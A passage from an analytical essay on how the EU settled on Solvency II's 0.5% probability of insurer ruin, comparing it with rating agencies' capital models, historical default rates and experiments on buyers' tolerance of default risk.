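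On this measure, the increase for non-life insurers was much smaller than it appeared from the nominal ratios. For life insurers, the requirement fell, sometimes by half, in countries where they had recorded assets at their purchase price, and rose in countries where they already used market values.

The Commission also compared the capital that insurers had with the capital they would need. Sixteen countries reported that non-life insurers would have a thinner margin over the new requirement than over the old one, and eleven reported the same for life insurers. In most of these countries, the average insurer still had more capital than it needed. The industry as a whole could meet the new standard without raising money, but a "not insignificant number" of non-life insurers could not. These included some small companies, most of which sold a single type of insurance or belonged to their policyholders.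 Part of their difficulty came from an adjustment for size, which the Commission dropped before the next trial.

The evidence was weaker than these numbers suggest. The Commission called the results "purely indicative and provisional", because CEIOPS had designed QIS2 to test the formula for calculating capital rather than the level of safety. QIS2 left out insurance groups and insurers' own models, and didn't apply the new definition of what counts as capital. A European Central Bank study had also found that insurers were already changing their investments in anticipation of Solvency II.

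Industry critics focused on the assumptions behind the formula. QIS2 used a 40% fall in share prices and a 20% fall in property prices as its shocks, which insurers called overly conservative for companies that hold shares for decades. The French and British finance ministries wrote to the Commission about it in March 2007, and the Commission agreed to test a version in which the shock depends on how long an insurer expects to keep its shares. According to the Commission, these critics didn't object to the 99.5% target but thought QIS2 had overestimated the losses that correspond to it. Assuming a smaller fall in share prices reduces an insurer's capital requirement, as tolerating a higher probability of insolvency would, but insurers can ask for it without arguing publicly for more insolvencies.

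### How far 0.5% ratified existing practice

For the industry as a whole, 0.5% was close to existing practice. The British regulator already used the figure. The benchmark was a rating that Standard & Poor's described as "good", one step above "vulnerable". By the trial's measure, the average insurer already had a chance of ruin below 0.5%. The new standard mainly affected weaker insurers, which would need more capital. It also stopped stronger insurers from later falling to the much lower level that the old rules permitted.

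Existing practice can be useful evidence of how much capital is enough, because insurers had chosen their capital under pressure from investors, reinsurers and large commercial customers, some of whom can judge an insurer's finances. But the case for regulating solvency is that most policyholders can't. If they could, they might have insisted on more capital than insurers held in 2006, or accepted less in return for lower premiums. The trial showed that 0.5% was affordable, but not that it was the right amount of protection, because insurers with enough capital for 0.5% also had enough for 1%.

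The missing comparison would have been fairly simple to sketch. Suppose the house insurer described earlier needs exactly its €30 million of capital to meet the 0.5% standard. Moving it to the bottom of the A band would take 25% more capital, or €7.5 million. If investors want an extra 5% a year on that money, the extra capital would cost €375,000 a year, or about 0.4% of the €100 million customers pay in premiums. If losses follow a normal distribution, the yearly chance of ruin would fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,600. With the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, it would fall only to about 1 in 310.

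A policyholder might think either of those a good or a bad bargain, depending on how much she would lose in an insolvency and whether a guarantee scheme would repay her. The European Commission wrote that a stricter standard would raise costs and weaken EU insurers against foreign competitors, but Annex B9 does not quantify either effect or state how many insolvencies a stricter standard would prevent.

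### Why VaR won

The Commission had also left open whether to use VaR or TVaR, and that choice caused more argument than the 0.5% did. *The pathways to probability*, a late-2006 article in the financial press, reported that finance ministry officials had debated it at a closed meeting with the Commission on 30 November. Henrik Bjerre-Nielsen, the chairman of CEIOPS, had complained about the British Treasury's interventions in the project, and told an industry conference that "regulators should not be subject to political instructions."

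According to Annex B10 of the impact assessment, many supervisors wanted TVaR because VaR ignores the size of extreme losses and occasionally penalizes pooling risks. They also argued that a standard should take account of extreme events because these can "trigger" the insolvency of a company that is already vulnerable.

For this last argument, the Commission cited the EU supervisors' joint study that Sharma had chaired, the Conference of Insurance Supervisory Services' *Prudential Supervision of Insurance Undertakings* (2002). According to the International Actuarial Association's summary, the study's main finding was that the immediate cause of an insurer's failure is always a concrete loss, but the real cause usually lies much earlier and is more abstract. This finding only partly supports TVaR. TVaR would make an insurer hold more capital against the extreme event that finally makes it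 fail, but neither measure would detect the earlier weakness. To find that weakness, supervisors need to examine how the company is run.

The Commission agreed that TVaR was "an excellent risk measure in theory" but preferred VaR on practical grounds. Managers find VaR easier to understand. Most insurers and banks already used it, so it would cost less to introduce, and a small insurer could approximate it with a single stress test. TVaR requires estimates of the worst losses, for which insurers often lack data, and the Commission feared that they would resort to "haphazard assumptions". As an example, it cited Hurricane Katrina, which it described as a once-in-35-years event and therefore extremely difficult to analyse statistically.

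The cost argument is persuasive for small insurers, but the Katrina example is an argument against VaR as well as TVaR. If there are too few data to analyse an event that happens every 35 years, there are also too few to locate VaR's 1-in-200 threshold. TVaR is harder to estimate because it also requires the average loss beyond that threshold, but the Commission was wrong to treat VaR as concerning "normal" circumstances.

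It also claimed that the choice of measure did not affect the overall level of safety, since a regulator could lower the confidence level for TVaR until it gave the same probability of ruin. According to *The pathways to probability*, people often treated 99% TVaR as equivalent to 99.5% VaR, while Swiss research put the equivalent at 99.6%. The Swiss figure is correct for a normal distribution, but no single conversion works for every insurer. In the earlier example, moving from 99.5% VaR to 99% TVaR slightly reduced Insurer A's requirement but multiplied Insurer B's by more than five. Even a TVaR level that left the industry's total capital unchanged would shift the burden towards insurers like B.

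The Commission didn't account for this when it scored the two measures. The four objectives it used were harmonised rules, fair treatment of small insurers, consistent supervision and compatibility with banking. They didn't include policyholder protection, which had been one of the three objectives for choosing the probability. The Commission did say that VaR's exclusion of very extreme events generally had no significant practical consequences, but it gave no evidence.

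Its final compromise made VaR the standard measure but allowed insurers with their own models to use TVaR if they showed that it protected policyholders equally well. Reinsurers, many of which already used TVaR, could keep their models. The supervisors' main concern remained, because an insurer with unusually large extreme losses had no reason to choose TVaR, which would reveal them.

Bjerre-Nielsen had a point about political interference in the technical parts of the dispute, such as how accurately an insurer can estimate extreme losses, which is a question for actuaries. But the choice of 0.5% is a value judgment, and so is whether an insolvency that leaves policyholders short by 900 should count for more than one that leaves them short by 10. Elected governments have at least as good a claim as supervisors to make those judgments.

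### The wording of the directive

The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the directive in November 2009. Article 101 requires capital equal to the value-at-risk of an insurer's basic own funds "subject to a confidence level of 99,5 % over a one ...". The preamble says that capital should give policyholders "reasonable assurance" of payment, and expresses this as one ruin in 200 cases. It doesn't explain the choice of 200 over 100 or 500. Article 101 doesn't mention the comparison with BBB ratings, which had been the Commission's main way of describing how safe the standard was.

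Lawmakers put the percentage in the directive, so changing it takes a new law. Most of the assumptions that turn it into an amount of money, such as how far share prices fall in a 1-in-200 year, are in more detailed rules that the Commission can amend more easily. Insurers and finance ministries had focused on those assumptions during the trials, and they could keep contesting them without renegotiating the 0.5%.

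## The default probabilities rating agencies aim at

When the European Commission proposed a 0.5% chance of ruin, it compared that standard to a BBB rating from Standard & Poor's, now S&P Global Ratings. According to the agency's *2024 Annual Global Financial Services Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025), BBB insurers defaulted at an average rate of 0.16% a year between 1981 and 2024, about a third of 0.5%. Insurers rated BB, a full grade lower, had the default rate closest to 0.5%.

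The Commission may still have been right, because the two figures measure different things. The EU's 0.5% comes from a model of losses, whereas a default rate counts the insurers that failed even though their managers and supervisors tried to prevent it. Rating agencies use both kinds of figure, and in their own numbers the two can differ widely.

### What a rating claims

A financial strength rating is an agency's opinion of an insurer's future ability to pay its policyholders. It doesn't cover willingness to pay, because insurers and customers often disagree about whether a claim is valid (Shipperlee, 2016, *Understanding financial strength ratings and default rates*). The rating normally applies to the company that issued the policy rather than to the whole group.

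S&P's ratings run from AAA through AA, A and BBB (investment grade) to BB, B and CCC (speculative grade). A plus or minus marks the top or bottom of a grade. S&P presents the ratings as a ranking, in which A insurers should default less often than BBB insurers, but it doesn't promise a probability of default for any grade. Its yearly default studies let readers check whether the ranking held. The agencies use explicit probabilities only in the models they use to judge an insurer's capital.

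### S&P's capital model

S&P replaced ten sets of capital rules with a single one in November 2023. S&P Global Ratings' *What is Risk-Based Capital in Insurance?* describes the parts of the calculation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysts add up the insurer's total adjusted capital, meaning everything it has available to absorb losses. This includes some reserves that work like equity.
2. They calculate a charge for each risk, such as a fall in share prices, a pandemic or borrowers failing to repay. The charge is the loss at a chosen confidence level.
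3. They combine the charges, allowing for the fact that the risks don't all materialise together. Charges of €30 million and €40 million add up to €70 million if the two losses always coincide, but to only €50 million if they are unrelated and the analysts use the usual square-root formula.
4. They compare the insurer's capital with the combined requirement, and repeat this at four confidence levels.

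S&P calls the four levels moderate, substantial, severe and extreme stress. MetLife Investment Management, discussing the proposal, gives them as 99.5%, 99.8%, 99.95% and 99.99%. S&P set the charges for the three higher levels by multiplying the 99.5% charges by 1.2, 1.4 and 1.65, rather than estimating each level separately.

Whether those multiples match the percentages depends on the shape of the loss distribution. The last two columns of the table below show an insurer's chance of ruin at each level of capital under the normal and heavy-tailed distributions from earlier, assuming the 99.5% charge is exactly right.

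| Stress level | Confidence level | Multiple of the 99.5% charge | Stated chance of a larger loss | Chance if losses are normal | Chance if losses are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 99.5% | 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Substantial | 99.8% | 1.2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 290 |
| Severe | 99.95% | 1.4 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 390 |
| Extreme | 99.99% | 1.65 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 540 |

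S&P's multiples fall between the two, which is a reasonable compromise. But nobody has data on 10,000 comparable years, so in practice "99.99%" means holding 65% more capital than the 1-in-200 charge requires.

The earlier rules, from 2010, used lower percentages, which S&P Global Ratings lists in its slides on the change as 97.2%, 99.4%, 99.7% and 99.9%. At the time, S&P named the levels after ratings, from BBB for 97.2% to AAA for 99.9%. The revision cut the stated chance of a loss beyond the lowest level from 2.8% to 0.5%.

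Despite the size of this change, S&P expected to change only about 10% of insurers' ratings, mostly by one step, and to raise more than it lowered, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Insurer Risk-Based Capital Adequacy* (2023), a presentation of the final proposal. The higher charges were offset because S&P had also become more generous about what counts as capital and how much insurers gain from spreading their risks. An agency can therefore move the confidence level attached to a given strength of capital by more than two percentage points and leave almost all of its ratings unchanged. S&P uses the percentages to rank insurers and didn't derive the ratings from them.

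Capital is also only one of the things S&P looks at. S&P calls the model a "quantitative starting point" for its view of an insurer's capital and earnings. It then considers the insurer's competitive position, exposure to unusual risks, management and access to cash, along with any support from a parent company and the finances of the insurer's home country. S&P expected the new rules to change the capital and earnings score of up to 30% of insurers, but the overall rating of only a third as many.

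### AM Best's capital ratio

AM Best, an American agency that specialises in insurers, condenses its capital model into one number, Best's Capital Adequacy Ratio (BCAR). AM Best (2022) defines it as

$$\mathrm{BCAR} = \frac{\text{available capital} - \text{required capital}}{\text{available capital}} \times 100$$

An insurer with €40 million of capital that needs €30 million has a BCAR of 25. A negative score means that it has less than it needs. To make up for VaR's neglect of the worst losses, AM Best (2017) calculates the ratio at several confidence levels. The agency then turns the scores into a verdict:

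| Assessment | BCAR score |
|---|---|
| Strongest | Above 25 at 99.6% |
| Very strong | Above 10 and up to 25 at 99.6% |
| Strong | Above 0 at 99.5%, but no more than 10 at 99.6% |
| Adequate | Above 0 at 99%, but not at 99.5% |
| Weak | Above 0 at 95%, but not at 99% |
| Very weak | 0 or below at 95% |

To get the best assessment, an insurer needs a third more capital than the 99.6% requirement. If the model were right, an insurer with exactly that much capital would have about a 1 in 4,900 chance of ruin if losses followed a normal distribution, and a 1 in 440 chance if they followed the heavy-tailed distribution.

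For insurers whose claims take years to settle, AM Best's "strong" is a stricter standard than the EU minimum, although both use 99.5%. Suppose an insurer has set aside €100 million for claims that courts may take ten years to settle. The EU's test measures how much the estimated cost of those claims could rise within the next year. AM Best (2018) measures how much it could rise by the time the insurer has settled the last claim, which generally leads to a larger requirement at the same percentage.

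The final rating is a matter of adding and subtracting. AM Best begins with the strength of the balance sheet, where it weighs BCAR alongside matters such as liquidity and the quality of reinsurance. In the scheme that AM Best (2019) sets out, analysts can then adjust the rating by these numbers of steps:

- up to two up or three down for operating performance
- up to two either way for the business profile
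- one up or as many as four down for risk management

They can also move it one step for any other reason, but these additions together can't raise it by more than two steps. Poor risk management can therefore lower an insurer's rating far more than good risk management can raise it. That emphasis fits the EU supervisors' findings on why insurers fail.

AM Best used to publish a guide linking BCAR scores to likely ratings, but insurers were reading the score as if it were the rating. The agency dropped the guide from its revised method to "close the gap between the real and perceived role of BCAR", an executive said in a webinar reported by Carrier Management (2016). A decade later, AM Best's *Strong Annuity Market Growth Shifting Life/Annuity Insurers’ Risk Profiles* still warned that scores don't always match the agency's final view of a balance sheet.

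The other two large agencies, Moody's and Fitch, put less public emphasis on confidence levels. Moody's scores insurers on a list of financial ratios and judgments that includes capital. Fitch has its own capital model, Prism, and treats the result as one of several inputs.

### How often rated insurers default

For each year from 1981 to 2024, S&P's study follows every insurer that S&P rated at the start of the year. There were 34 in 1981 and 876 at the peak in 2016. The yearly figures add up to 56 defaults in about 24,000 insurer-years, where an insurer-year is one insurer observed for one year.

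| Rating at the start | Defaulted within one year | Defaulted within ten years | No longer rated after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 1.54% | 21% |
| AA | 0.04% | 1.53% | 30% |
| A | 0.08% | 1.44% | 35% |
| BBB | 0.16% | 2.57% | 43% |
| BB | 0.50% | 8.60% | 56% |
| B | 1.35% | 11.96% | 52% |

S&P Global (2026) lists a newer edition, published in April 2026, but one more year can hardly move averages that cover 44.

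Over one year, insurers' default rates rise as their ratings fall. Over ten years, the top three grades are indistinguishable, although AAA insurers have the highest default rate of the three. Four insurers that S&P first rated AAA eventually defaulted. Three were North American life insurers that had put too much money into property and risky bonds, and failed in the early 1990s when worried policyholders withdrew their savings. The fourth, Ambac, was a bond insurer with large exposures to American subprime mortgages. The AAA figure is unreliable because few insurers have ever held that rating, and because S&P follows a new group of insurers from each year, so one failure can be counted several times. Even so, someone buying a forty-year pension shouldn't assume that an insurer rated AAA today is much safer than one rated A.

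The last column matters because insurers often stop being rated before they fail. S&P tries to track them for its ten-year figures, but leaves them out of the one-year rates if they lost their rating before the year began. Leaving such insurers out can make a large difference. *Best's Impairment Rate and Rating Transition Study* (2026) reports that none of the American insurers rated by AM Best became impaired in 2025. AM Best counts an insurer as impaired once a court or similar authority has publicly placed it under supervision or in liquidation. Yet natural catastrophes had impaired 22 insurers in the five years to 2025. Nearly all the insurers impaired by catastrophes since 2012 had either given up their AM Best rating beforehand or never had one.

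The agencies also measure different things. AM Best's measure is usually broader than default, because a regulator may step in while an insurer can still pay, as Insurance Times noted when AM Best published its first study of this kind, which ran to 2002. S&P counts missed payments and some takeovers by regulators. Its study also uses ratings of each company's general creditworthiness, which cover debts to lenders as well as to policyholders.

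### Testing the BBB comparison

The Commission's claim that 99.5% roughly corresponds to BBB can mean that a BBB insurer defaults about once in 200 years. In S&P's record, the rate is about once in 600 years. The study's percentages imply seven defaults in about 4,300 BBB insurer-years, whereas an annual rate of 0.5% would have produced about 22. If defaults were independent, seven would be consistent with a true annual rate between 0.07% and 0.33%. Defaults tend to cluster, so the real uncertainty is wider, but 0.5% still looks too high for BBB as a whole.

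The match with BB is uncertain because it rests on about six defaults in 1,200 insurer-years, which would fit any true rate from 0.2% to 1.1%. The data are even thinner for the finer grades. Insurers rated BBB− defaulted at 0.43% a year and those rated BB+ at 0.77%, while those rated BB−, which should be riskier than both, had no defaults. Shipperlee put the EU standard at about BB+, using S&P's figures for all companies, most of which aren't insurers. Overall, 0.5% a year lies somewhere around the border between BBB and BB. Over ten years it accumulates to 4.9%, which also falls between the two grades' ten-year default rates.

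The Commission could instead have meant that a BBB insurer holds enough capital to survive 99.5% of modelled years. This reading fits its argument better, because it described BBB by the amount of capital S&P considered necessary. But from 2010 until 2023, S&P's own model set the BBB level at 97.2%. On that scale, the EU's 99.5% standard was slightly stricter than S&P's requirement for an A.

S&P's figures for BBB also show how little a modelled probability and a default rate have to do with each other. Its model allowed a 2.8% chance of losses beyond the BBB level of capital, and BBB insurers defaulted at 0.16% a year, about one-seventeenth of that. Several things could account for the gap:

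- An insurer with a BBB rating may have much more capital than the BBB level and owe its modest rating to a weak business.
- Managers who see losses coming can raise money, stop selling policies or sell the company.
- Supervisors can force them to do so before the insurer misses a payment.
- The model's charges may have been too cautious.

Other causes work in the opposite direction, since insurers also default because of fraud or a sudden demand for cash, which a capital model may leave out.

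The low default rate of BBB insurers therefore doesn't prove that the Commission set its standard too low. If managers and supervisors rescue two of every three insurers whose capital would otherwise run out, a modelled 0.5% probability of insolvency would produce a default rate of about 0.17%, almost exactly the BBB figure. But nobody has shown that they rescue that many, and a different rescue rate would make 0.5% match another rating.

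Using default rates to justify a capital standard is also partly circular. Regulators already required capital and intervened in weak insurers throughout the period S&P studied. Their rules helped to keep defaults low, so no one can tell from a low default rate alone which rule was needed. The low rate is evidence that capital, management and supervision together kept most rated insurers out of default. To isolate the effect of the capital standard, a regulator would need to know what happened to insurers that held little more than the minimum.

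Using the agencies' models to justify the standard may now be circular too. In 2023 S&P raised the level it had once called BBB to 99.5% over one year, which is also the EU's standard. S&P may have had its own reasons for choosing that figure, but if it took the figure from regulators, they can't cite its model as independent support for 99.5%.

### Why insurers hold more than the law requires

S&P's median insurer has an A rating, and at the end of 2024 only 11% of the insurers it rated were below investment grade. Most of them therefore belong to rating groups with default rates well under 0.5%. One reason, apart from what customers want, is that insurers try to stay above the regulatory requirement. An insurer that holds exactly the EU requirement and makes no profit on average has about an even chance of falling below it within a year, and would then have to answer to its supervisor.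 To cut that chance to 10%, an insurer with normally distributed losses needs about 150% of the requirement. Its chance of ruin would then be around 1 in 17,000, even if its managers only wanted to avoid breaching the requirement.

An insurer can lose much of its business after a rating downgrade, even if it is still fully able to pay claims. Companies that buy large policies, the brokers who advise them, and insurers that buy reinsurance commonly refuse to deal with insurers or reinsurers rated below A−. Some reinsurance contracts also let the buyer cancel or demand collateral if the reinsurer's rating drops.

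Insurers manage their capital with this in mind. After S&P changed its rules, the reinsurance broker Gallagher advised insurers that stood to lose from the change, in *S&P Rating Criteria Prompts Reinsurance Rethink*, that they could improve their capital position by buying more reinsurance. For example, they could insure against old claims costing more than expected or pass those claims to another company. These deals can reduce an insurer's risk, but an insurer that buys one for its rating will reinsure the risks for which S&P requires the most capital, which may not be the ones most likely to ruin it.

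The A− floor is the best available evidence of what informed buyers will tolerate. Insurers with that rating defaulted at 0.09% a year, less than a fifth of the rate the EU accepts. Professional buyers can evidently get cover that safe at a price they're willing to pay, and the extra capital may add little to that price (about 0.4% in the earlier house-insurer example). However, these buyers choose insurers by letter grade rather than by probability of default. Brokers also have a reason to insist on an A− rating even if the client would accept more risk, because it protects them from blame if the insurer fails.

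Householders behave differently from businesses. Catastrophes impaired 13 insurers in 2021 and 2022, all based in Florida or Louisiana, where hurricanes had caused the losses. People had bought policies from companies without an AM Best rating, though some of these companies had ratings from smaller agencies. Householders might tolerate more risk than businesses do, but they may equally have had no better-rated insurer to choose from, or not have known the difference. American states also run guarantee schemes, so even householders who knew the difference had less reason to pay extra for safety.

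## Why regulators accept some failures, and how many

Insurers will sometimes fail however much capital they hold, and British regulators have argued that they shouldn't try to prevent every failure, even where they could. In September 2003 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, insurers and investment firms, published *Reasonable expectations*, a paper defending what it called its non-zero-failure regime. The paper gives good reasons for rejecting a target of zero, but most of them don't help a regulator choose between 0.5% and, say, 0.1%. That choice requires an estimate of what capital costs and a judgment about how bad unpaid claims are.

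### The case against a target of zero

According to Investment Executive's *Onus partly on consumers, FSA says* (2003), part of the FSA's case was that the law required it to secure an appropriate degree of protection for consumers rather than complete protection. An FSA official, Eyre (2004), made the economic case at more length in *Enfoque regulatorio en un mundo de riesgo no-cero* and considered two ways of trying to stop firms from failing.

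A regulator could make insurers hold only safe assets such as government bonds. Savers would then earn less, because life insurers could no longer pool their money in shares and company bonds. Or it could raise capital requirements until failure was almost impossible. Insurers would have to pay investors for the extra capital, and Eyre thought some would chase higher profits in unfamiliar lines of business, which would make them more likely to fail. Neither method would prevent every failure, because no capital rule can eliminate fraud.

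The point about unfamiliar business is somewhat weaker now than in 2004, because Solvency II, unlike the old fixed percentages, generally makes insurers hold more capital when they take more risk.

The FSA also saw failure as "the counterpart to competitive success". A new insurer has no track record and may depend on a single product, so it is more likely to fail than an established one. A regulator that tolerated no failures would have to turn most newcomers away, and existing insurers could then charge more and innovate less. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which has supervised British insurers since 2013, describes competition as effective when firms enter, expand and leave the market. But *The Prudential Regulation Authority's approach to insurance supervision* (2023) adds that solid minimum standards can help newcomers by making customers more willing to trust them (its example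 is new banks). Capital rules therefore help new firms up to a point and keep them out beyond it, though neither regulator says where that point lies.

Another reason is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Eyre argued that if the state guaranteed nobody would lose money, customers would have no reason to check whether a company was sound, and its managers would have less reason to be careful. As a warning, he cited the collapse of American savings banks in the 1980s and early 1990s, which cost about $180 billion, or 3% of the country's GDP. The FSA thought occasional failures teach customers to be careful, which makes worse failures less likely.

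Moral hazard is a reason not to rescue every company or repay every loss, but it isn't a reason to require less capital. Owners with €60 million at stake lose more from a bad gamble than owners with €30 million, so a higher requirement should make them more careful. The idea that customers learn from failures is also hard to reconcile with the main reason for solvency rules, that most policyholders can't judge an insurer's finances. Eyre accepted that customers can discipline insurers only if they understand the risk and act on it. A failure may frighten householders without helping them tell which insurer will fail next.

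Supervision costs money too. In March 2004 the FSA had about 2,400 staff to supervise 10,700 firms, and it gave little attention to the 89% whose failure would do the least damage. Eyre suggested that consumers demand too much regulation because its cost is hidden in the price of financial products. But the risk of insolvency is at least as hard to see, so consumers who notice neither could just as easily demand too little.

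The PRA has kept the FSA's position. "We do not seek to operate a zero-failure regime," it writes, and insurers "should be allowed to fail", preferably in an orderly way that keeps policyholders covered and needs little public money. It also gives a reason for treating insurers differently from banks. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at once and lend the money for years, which insurers don't usually do, so a loss of confidence can bring down one bank after another. The European Commission gave no reason for the difference when it set insurers' 0.5% beside banks' 0.1%. Eyre cites a Bank of England study in which banking crises cost the governments of seven developed countries an average of 12% of GDP.

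### Putting a price on unpaid claims

A regulator who has given up on zero can compare the cost of capital with the harm it prevents. Let $X$ be an insurer's loss over the year and $K$ its capital. Each euro of capital costs $c$ a year, and the regulator treats each euro of unpaid claims as being as bad as $w$ euros of ordinary cost. The best amount of capital makes this total as small as possible:

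$$cK + w\,E[\max(X-K,\,0)]$$

The first term is the yearly cost of the capital. The second is the average amount of unpaid claims, multiplied by the weight.

Suppose the regulator requires one more euro of capital. That costs $c$. The extra euro pays claims only in years when the loss exceeds $K$, so on average it reduces unpaid claims by $P(X>K)$, which is worth $w\,P(X>K)$ to the regulator. It should keep adding capital while that benefit is larger than $c$, and stop when the two are equal:

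$$P(X>K) = \frac{c}{w}$$

The target probability of ruin therefore depends only on the cost of capital and the weight. The distribution of losses determines how much capital an insurer needs to reach that target.

Solvency II originally assumed a cost of capital of 6% a year when calculating the risk margin. At that rate, a 0.5% probability of ruin is the best choice if $w$ is 12. No regulator has stated this weight, and the closest equivalent in the EU's official justification is the Commission's table of plus signs. A regulator who considered a euro of unpaid claims no worse than any other euro of cost would set $w$ at 1 and accept a 6% chance of ruin.

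| Yearly cost of capital | Best probability of ruin if the weight is 12 | Weight implied by 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.17%, or 1 in 600 | 4 |
| 4% | 0.33%, or 1 in 300 | 8 |
| 6% | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.83%, or 1 in 120 | 20 |

The right value of $c$ is uncertain. It should include only the extra cost of keeping money in an insurer rather than in a similar investment elsewhere, such as additional tax. Rees and colleagues assumed no extra cost. With $c$ at zero, the formula gives the same result as theirs, a best probability of zero. If a regulator lowers its estimate of $c$ from 6% to 2% but leaves the standard at 0.5%, it has in effect cut the weight on unpaid claims from 12 to 4.

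The weight affects whether a regulator would require more capital from the house insurer, which has just enough to meet the 0.5% standard. If the insurer's losses follow a normal distribution, its policyholders lose an average of about €18,000 a year through insolvency. Another €7.5 million of capital would cost €450,000 a year at 6% and reduce that loss by about €16,000, so each extra euro of claims paid would cost €27. With the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, policyholders lose an average of €150,000 a year and the same capital would save them €30,000, at a cost of €15 per euro. A regulator with a weight of 12 would reject the extra capital under either distribution. With a weight of 20, it would require the capital only if it believed losses were heavy-tailed.

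To defend a weight of 12, a regulator would have to point to harms beyond unpaid claims, such as months of delay, legal costs, or people losing confidence in sound insurers. Economists often assume that a euro is worth twice as much to someone with half the wealth. On that assumption, a euro becomes twelve times as valuable to a household only after the household has lost eleven-twelfths of its wealth. When the house insurer can pay 93 cents per euro, a household with a €200,000 claim loses about €14,000, which hurts but is well short of eleven-twelfths of its wealth.

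Those harms differ by product. The PRA says that the appropriate degree of protection can vary with the type of product and policyholder, and it singles out annuities, which may provide most of a pensioner's income. If unpaid pensions had a weight of 24 and unpaid claims for broken phones a weight of 6, the formula would give a 0.25% chance of ruin for the pension provider and 1% for the phone insurer, whereas Solvency II applies 0.5% to both.

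The formula is also a better argument for VaR than the one the Commission gave. The capital that minimises total cost is the VaR at a confidence level of $1 - c/w$, however large the losses beyond it. Insurers A and B each have capital of 100, but in a ruinous year A loses 110 and B loses 1,000. Raising B's capital to 1,000 would cost 54 a year and prevent 4.5 of expected unpaid claims, which at a weight of 12 is also worth 54. Raising A's capital to 110 would cost 0.6 and prevent harm worth 0.6, so neither increase is worth more than it costs.

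B is still the more harmful business. With capital of 100 each, the total cost is 6.6 a year for A and 60 for B, in both cases 6% of the insurer's TVaR. VaR can therefore be the right guide to how much capital an insurer should hold, while TVaR measures how costly its risk is. This assumes that every unpaid euro carries the same weight. If leaving policyholders short by 900 is more than ninety times as bad as leaving them short by 10, B should hold more capital, as the supervisors who preferred TVaR wanted.

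The formula also leaves out Munch and Smallwood's point that managers respond to a new capital requirement.

Fields in which people talk of zero tolerance can be understood as using a very high weight. *What makes good conduct regulation*, a speech from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives air traffic control and nuclear safety as examples and says that rules on how financial firms treat customers can't work that way. In the formula, a weight of 6,000 would lower the 6% case to 1 in 100,000, but no finite weight would lower it to zero as long as safety costs anything.

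### What buyers would pay to avoid default

Researchers have tried to measure how much people dislike the risk that an insurer won't pay. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The students gave the most they would pay for full cover, then for an otherwise identical policy with a 1% chance that the insurer wouldn't pay after a fire. The median fell from $700 to $500.

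The researchers found much the same in other groups, although for cars and investments they fixed the price of certain cover themselves.

| Who answered | What the policy covered | Median price, certain to pay | Median price, 1% chance of not paying | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
| The same students | $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
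| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, predicts a much smaller cut. For someone who would pay $700 for full cover, Wakker and colleagues calculated a cut of about $7. They tried 20 versions of the theory, including some that assumed an extreme dislike of risk, and none predicted a cut above 1.4%.

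They explained the difference with prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. Under a weighting formula that fits other experiments, people treat the 1 in 20,000 chance of a fire that the insurer doesn't pay for as about 1.2%, and the 1 in 200 chance of any fire as about 5.2%. Unpaid fires then seem to make up 23% of all fires rather than 1%, so the theory predicts a price cut of 23%.

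All these answers were hypothetical, as were those in *Is default risk acceptable when purchasing insurance* (Zimmer, Schade and Gründl, 2009). In that study, a considerable share of people refused to accept any default risk, and others wanted large discounts. Their answers did not differ systematically when the researchers described the risk in words rather than numbers, or blamed non-payment on insolvency rather than on the insurer's handling of claims.

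*An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance* (Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with real money. The researchers asked 181 people, most of them students in Germany, to imagine inheriting a coin collection worth €800 that had a 5% chance of being stolen. Participants named the most they would pay for each of four policies, with default risks of 0%, 1%, 2% and 3%. Each policy had a selling price sealed in an envelope beforehand, and anyone who had offered at least that much would buy the policy at the sealed price, so nobody could gain by misstating what it was worth to them. One participant, chosen by lot, would receive the €800 for real, pay for any insurance and face the risk of theft.

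Thirteen people wouldn't pay for any of the policies. The median price the other 168 would pay was €54 with no default risk, €49 at 1% (9% less), €40 at 2% (26% less) and €29 at 3% (46% less). A 1% default risk lowered the price much less than in the hypothetical surveys, and only six people insisted on a policy with no risk. But participants saw the four policies side by side, which may have made them focus more on default than a real buyer would.

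These prices imply a value for $w$, although none of the researchers calculated it. The Stanford students gave up $200 to avoid a 1 in 20,000 chance of $125,000 in unpaid claims. The average loss from that risk is $6.25, so $w$ is 200/6.25 = 32. The table below shows the same calculation for the German participants, and the results of applying the formula with a 6% cost of capital.

| Answers used | Price given up | Average unpaid claims avoided | Implied weight | Best probability of ruin |
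|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford students, 1% risk | $200 | $6.25 | 32 | 0.19%, or 1 in 530 |
| German participants, median, 1% risk | €5 | €0.40 | 12.5 | 0.48%, or 1 in 210 |
| German participants, median, 3% risk | €25 | €1.20 | 21 | 0.29%, or 1 in 350 |
| German participants, mean, 1% risk | €23 | €0.40 | 58 | 0.10%, or 1 in 960 |

The median at 1% risk almost exactly matches the EU's standard, but that is a coincidence, and the other answers all support a stricter one. Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that 0.5% is at the lenient end of what buyers want.

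One reason for caution is that the students' answers may be mistaken, and a regulator may not want to copy a mistake. Under expected utility theory, the student who would pay $700 for full cover should give up only $7 to avoid an expected $6.25 of unpaid claims. That weight of about 1.1 would justify a ruin probability of more than 5%. The EU's implied weight of 12 lies between this figure and the students' 32. If people overweight small risks because they misjudge them, a regulator who follows their answers will make them pay too much for safety. If they are thinking of the distress and delay that follow an unpaid claim, their answers reflect harms that the theory leaves out. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

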